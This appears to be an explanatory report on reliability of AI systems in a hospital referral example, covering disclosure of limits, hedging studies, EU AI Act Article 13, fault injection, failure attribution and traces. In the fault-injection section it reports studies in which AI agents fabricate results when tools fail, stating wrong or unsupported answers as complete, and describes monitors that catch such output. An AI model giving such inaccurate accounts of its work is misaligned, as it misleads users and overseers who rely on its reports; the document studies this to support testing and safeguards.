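*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. For the text reader, a description might be "misreads nine out of ten handwritten letters". A clerk could remember this and apply it without any figure on the screen, as long as it stayed true.

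### When an update moves the limit

Saleema Amershi and colleagues published Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019. Under these guidelines, designers should help users understand what a system can do and how well it performs. They should also have the system scale back its service when the user's goal is uncertain, limit disruptive changes when updating it, and inform users when it adds or updates capabilities.

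The advice about updates is easy to overlook because an update usually makes a system better on average. Suppose the old text reader misreads 54 of 60 handwritten letters and 10 of 250 ordinary faxes. The clerk has learned to check every handwritten letter and corrects all 54, so 10 wrong notes go out. A new reader misreads only 6 handwritten letters but 30 faxes. Total errors fall from 64 to 36, but if the clerk still checks only handwriting, 30 wrong notes go out instead of 10.

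Bansal and colleagues report an earlier experiment of theirs in which a more accurate update made teams perform worse when it made errors where users had learned to trust the old version. They recommend training new versions to avoid errors on cases the old one handled correctly. If that isn't possible, a message such as "now better with handwriting, worse with faxes" would tell the clerk what to check.

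### Do notices help or get in the way?

Sceptics argue that people ignore notices, that warnings put them off good answers, and that too many warnings overload them.

Some evidence suggests that people pay little attention to what a system shows them. The indicators that Warren and colleagues tested barely changed people's ratings. In the hedging experiment, people who received AI answers said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of questions but clicked on a link for only about a third, though some may have read just the links' titles. People did respond to hedges, however. When the hedges were impersonal, they agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers but only 70.9% of the hedged ones.

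Badly placed warnings also do harm. In that same group, people were right 94.8% of the time when the AI gave a correct answer without a hedge, and 83.1% when it hedged a correct answer. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. A hedge therefore cost about 12 points on a right answer and gained about 15 on a wrong one. If the same differences held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, hedging at random would change people's accuracy on the hedged answers by

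$$-0.9 \times 11.7 + 0.1 \times 15.2 \approx -9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

Defenders of notices reply that specific, well-timed notices work. A calculation supports specificity. Suppose the referral service sends out 900 notes on a busy day, 850 from clean printouts and ordinary faxes and 50 from faint faxes that staff had no time to read. Errors appear in 16 of the 850 and 10 of the 50. A clerk has time to check 50 notes. If all 900 have the same general warning, checking 50 at random will find 1.4 errors on average. If only the 50 notes from faint faxes have a warning, checking those will find 10. The other 16 errors are in notes without a warning, which the clerk may trust more as a result, like the interviewee who took high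 confidence to mean that the system had already checked.

The experiments also support being specific. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. Players who knew exactly when their AI agent would fail could work around the failures. The evidence on timing is weaker, because the studies of hedges and confidence indicators showed the doubt with the answer and did not compare earlier and later warnings. The case for early notices rests mostly on incidents such as the deleted partition and the crash in Tempe, where the alert came too late.

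These experiments were also too short to test overload. Warren and colleagues showed each person one answer, and the hedging experiment had eight questions. A clerk who has dismissed 500 notices may respond differently to the next one. The hospital could measure this by recording how often clerks open the scan after a notice and how often they then correct the note. If either rate falls over several months, the hospital should find out whether the clerks have stopped looking or the notices have become less accurate.

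### What Article 13 requires

European law will require suppliers to disclose some of these limits. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. They must make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These have to cover:

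- the system's intended purpose and its tested level of accuracy, including the measures used;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and specifications for its input data;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- the arrangements for human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output.

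If the referral service counts as high-risk, its provider would have to disclose the problem with handwriting, provided it knew about the problem or could have foreseen it. Handwritten letters are common enough that a provider could hardly call the problem unforeseeable.

Article 13 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU postponed it with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

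Even then, the instructions go to the hospital rather than to the clerk reading a note. A provider could state on page 40 of a manual that the text reader often misreads handwriting, while the screen shows "1.2 kg" in the same type as everything else. The hospital would have to train its staff about this or display a notice beside the weight. It could add the notice only if the text reader flags which letters are handwritten, so the hospital should ask for that signal before buying the system.

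## Testing a system for limits it does not report

A hospital buying a text reader can test whether the reader flags handwriting by feeding in handwritten letters and reading the notes that come out. This is a simple case of fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault on purpose and record how the whole system responds. The practice is much older than language models. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies fault injection to agents, one well-known form grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's live service.

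### Breaking a part on purpose

A test of the referral service could go like this:

1. Choose a component and a limit to test. Anything that the component's interface contract excludes is a candidate.
2. Collect letters for which doctors have already agreed on the right priority, and run the service on them without a fault.
3. Feed the component an input outside its contract, such as a handwritten letter. Alternatively, let it work normally and damage its output before the next component receives it, for example by changing "12 kg" to "1.2 kg".
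4. Run everything that follows, including the clerk's check, on a copy of the service so that no test note reaches a patient.
5. Check the log to confirm that the fault took effect.
6. Compare the final note with the doctors' answer and sort the run into one of three groups.

A run is flagged if any component signalled the trouble. It is harmlessly absorbed if nothing signalled the trouble but the note was right anyway, for example because the letter also mentioned suspected cancer and would be urgent at either weight. The remaining runs are wrong without a flag, and their share is the silent failure rate:

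$$\text{silent failure rate} = \frac{\text{runs that are wrong without a flag}}{\text{runs in which the fault took effect}}.$$

Suppose the hospital injects 200 faults, of which 120 are flagged, 30 are absorbed and 50 lead to wrong notes without a flag. The rate is 50/200 = 25%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

so the true rate for faults like these is probably between 19% and 31%. This assumes 200 separate letters. Ten faults in each of 20 letters would tell the hospital less, because one unusual letter could affect ten results.

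The 25% is a share of injected faults, so it depends on which faults the testers chose. Suppose they injected 100 database outages, which caused 5 silent failures, and 100 garbled weights, which caused 45. If outages affect 10 of the 1,000 daily letters and garbled weights affect 60, the hospital can expect $10 \times 0.05 + 60 \times 0.45 = 27.5$ silent failures a day, or about 39% of the 70 faults that occur in practice.

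Some faults are hard to cause in a real component, so programmers often replace it with a stand-in called a test double. The AI Alliance's *Component Design*, a guide for developers, recommends including doubles that deliberately return unacceptable outputs. It also says that final acceptance tests should never use doubles, because those tests are meant to check the full, real system.

### How agents respond to broken tools

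*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) sorted 2,100 runs in a similar way. Four agents worked on 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and a web server, while the researchers injected nine kinds of fault. A run counted as correct if the agent reached the right result, as an honest failure if it gave no result, and as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported one.

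| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cut short or otherwise degraded | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |
| All nine kinds | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported the total for all rows as $32,000 instead of $48,750. Missing rows are harder to notice than a refused permission because the remaining rows look like a complete table.

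The 38.3% figure is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where that fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If the agents fabricated nothing in those 84 runs, they fabricated something in more than half of the others. Testers therefore need to confirm that each fault took effect.

The fabrication rate also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although the two were correct about equally often. A larger model doesn't necessarily handle faults better. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), injected faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of two related models kept no greater share of its score than the smaller.

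Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered. Six models ran 1,920 trials. They treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials. If they were equally prone to false alarms in the faulty trials, the wrong value itself caused an alarm in only

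$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 44\%$$

of the cases that would otherwise have passed without comment. Adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection.

Agents also vary by chance. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a tester who ran each task once with a fault and once without would blame the fault for many chance differences. *AgentCheck* (2026), a debugging tool, removes one source of variation by holding every tool response constant except the one it damages. After a developer makes a fix, AgentCheck repeats the same fault.

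Faults can also occur in the messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages within teams of agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in task failure. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. That share rose to 76.2% among failures where part of a message's content was missing. If the failures without complete records were similar, about 17% of the faults that took effect ($0.802 \times 0.207$) ended in a failure with no immediate sign.

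### Testing the safeguards

Engineers can repeat the same faults with a safeguard switched on. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checked, for instance, whether the main figures in an answer appeared in any tool's output. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The later version's checks on the final answer would probably still pass the $32,000 total, because the agent had correctly added the rows it received.

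Slides from a July 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, report much larger effects. The safeguards they cover include circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component and send a fallback response, and quality gates, which check outputs between components. According to the slides, circuit breakers reduce spreading failures by 89% and quality gates catch 73% of silent degradation. Using three or more safeguards supposedly shortens recovery by 71%.

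The paper behind the slides, Paul and Nandy (2026) in *Compound AI System Reliability*, supports narrower claims. The slides compare "deployments" using "matched incident cohorts", but the paper describes fault injection on a single six-component test system, with no trials in live services. Recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes compared with a system that had only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is naive because many teams already retry failed requests automatically. The slides also state that no single safeguard shortens recovery by more than 40%, but in the paper, 40% is the largest share of failure types that any one safeguard addresses.

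One of the paper's incidents is also doubtful as described. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programs and then failed an equality check, but those are the same number in the 64-bit format that both programming languages normally use. The figures are best read as results from one test system, whose injected faults came from the paper's own list of failure types.

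### Repairing a part instead of breaking it

A tester can also replace a component's output with a better one and see how much the final result improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this with a system that writes captions for pictures in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). A visual detector listed words for what a picture contained. A language model wrote 500 likely captions from those words without receiving the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that fitted the picture best.

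Online workers corrected the components' outputs on 1,000 pictures. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected outputs, and workers rated the captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker. (The paper also reports the gains as 3%, 18%, 27% and 50%, which are relative to the original 57.8%.)

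Some repairs made captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Another picture showed a guitar, but the system's vocabulary did not include the word "guitar", so even repairing every component did not produce a satisfactory caption.

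The full set of repairs cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better components. But the method requires outputs that people can read and correct, and it estimates the benefit of nearly perfect repairs, which engineers may not be able to achieve.

### Finding the part that failed

After a silent failure, somebody has to work out which component caused it, a task called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The three experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure.

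Language models did badly at the same task. The best method for naming the agent gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step gave GPT-4o the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. The paper's abstract attributes both figures to "the best method", but they come from different ones. Accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps).

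Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on the same data with Claude Opus 5, including results for a method that maps how steps influence one another. In the table, algorithms designed the teams in the first set, and people designed the system in the second. The GPT-4o figures come from tests that did not give it the correct answer to the original task.

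| Method | Agent, algorithm-designed | Step, algorithm-designed | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, one step at a time | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues claimed a further gain of 3 to 4 percentage points in finding the step that caused a failure (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). Some of this accuracy may come from where errors tend to occur in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues that researchers should compare each method with a guess based only on a step's position.

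A method that is unreliable on individual failures can still be useful across many. Zhang and colleagues found that their three methods were often wrong about individual cases, but all three correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system made decisive errors most often. That may be all a hospital needs to decide which component to improve first.

### What a trace must record

To locate a failure, developers need a trace of what each component received as well as what it did. Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably locate the error from those logs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. If a priority note has the wrong weight and the trace shows only the note, developers can't tell whether the text reader misread the letter or the language model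 miscopied a correct reading.

Chen and colleagues built a set of 220 failures with fuller traces. For the referral service, a trace with similar contents would include:

- the task, the service's design, and each component's version, instructions and tools;
- the order of the steps and the component that acted at each one;
- the complete input to each step, including the scan, the extracted text and any flags;
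- the complete output of each step, before another component shortens or corrects it;
- every call to a tool, with its arguments, result and status.

An agent that searched full traces found the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system. The figure rose to 33% when the agent could rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction.

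Even a complete trace does not settle who was responsible. If the text reader garbles a weight and the clerk misses it, the text reader is responsible under Who&When's definition because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would hold the clerk responsible, because its job was to catch such mistakes while the note could still be corrected. The hospital should record both steps, since it could reasonably fix both.

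### Why replacing one part means retesting the whole

The teddy bear caption got worse because the language model could not make good use of a more accurate word list. The supplier's fix to the children's urgency scores harmed the referral service in a similar way.

Paul and Nandy describe a company whose search system converted documents and questions into lists of numbers and compared them. A scheduled job switched the model that converted the documents but not the one that converted the questions. The search still returned the usual number of documents, most of them presumably irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Testing either conversion model alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

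Suppose the hospital's old text reader outputs "###" for a word it can't read, and a rule sends every letter containing "###" to staff. A new reader makes fewer mistakes but always outputs a guess, so the rule never applies. The hospital repeats its 200 fault tests with the new reader. Thirty runs that were flagged or absorbed before are now wrong without a flag, and 10 that were wrong without a flag are now flagged or absorbed, so the silent failure rate rises from 25% to 35%.

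Because the faults are the same, the hospital can look only at the 40 runs that changed. If the new reader were no worse overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. The hospital should keep the old reader until the new one can mark unreadable words.

### What injected faults miss

If 200 injected faults cause no silent failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true silent failure rate for those kinds of fault is below about 1.5%. It learns nothing about kinds of fault that nobody thought to test, such as a scan that contains pages from two patients' letters.

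The grader may also fail to recognise a wrong output. If it misses a fifth of the 50 wrong notes in the first example, it will count 10 of them as absorbed and report a silent failure rate of 20% instead of 25%. A language model grader is especially likely to miss errors it would have made itself. Kaynar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing answers with known results. But they counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent replied only that it had written its results to a file. If the file contained a wrong total, the study would have missed a silent failure.

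The hospital can look for unlisted limits by having doctors compare a random sample of unflagged notes with the original scans. If a limit causes errors in 1% of notes, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 26% if the limit affects only one note in 1,000. The doctor also has to recognise the error.
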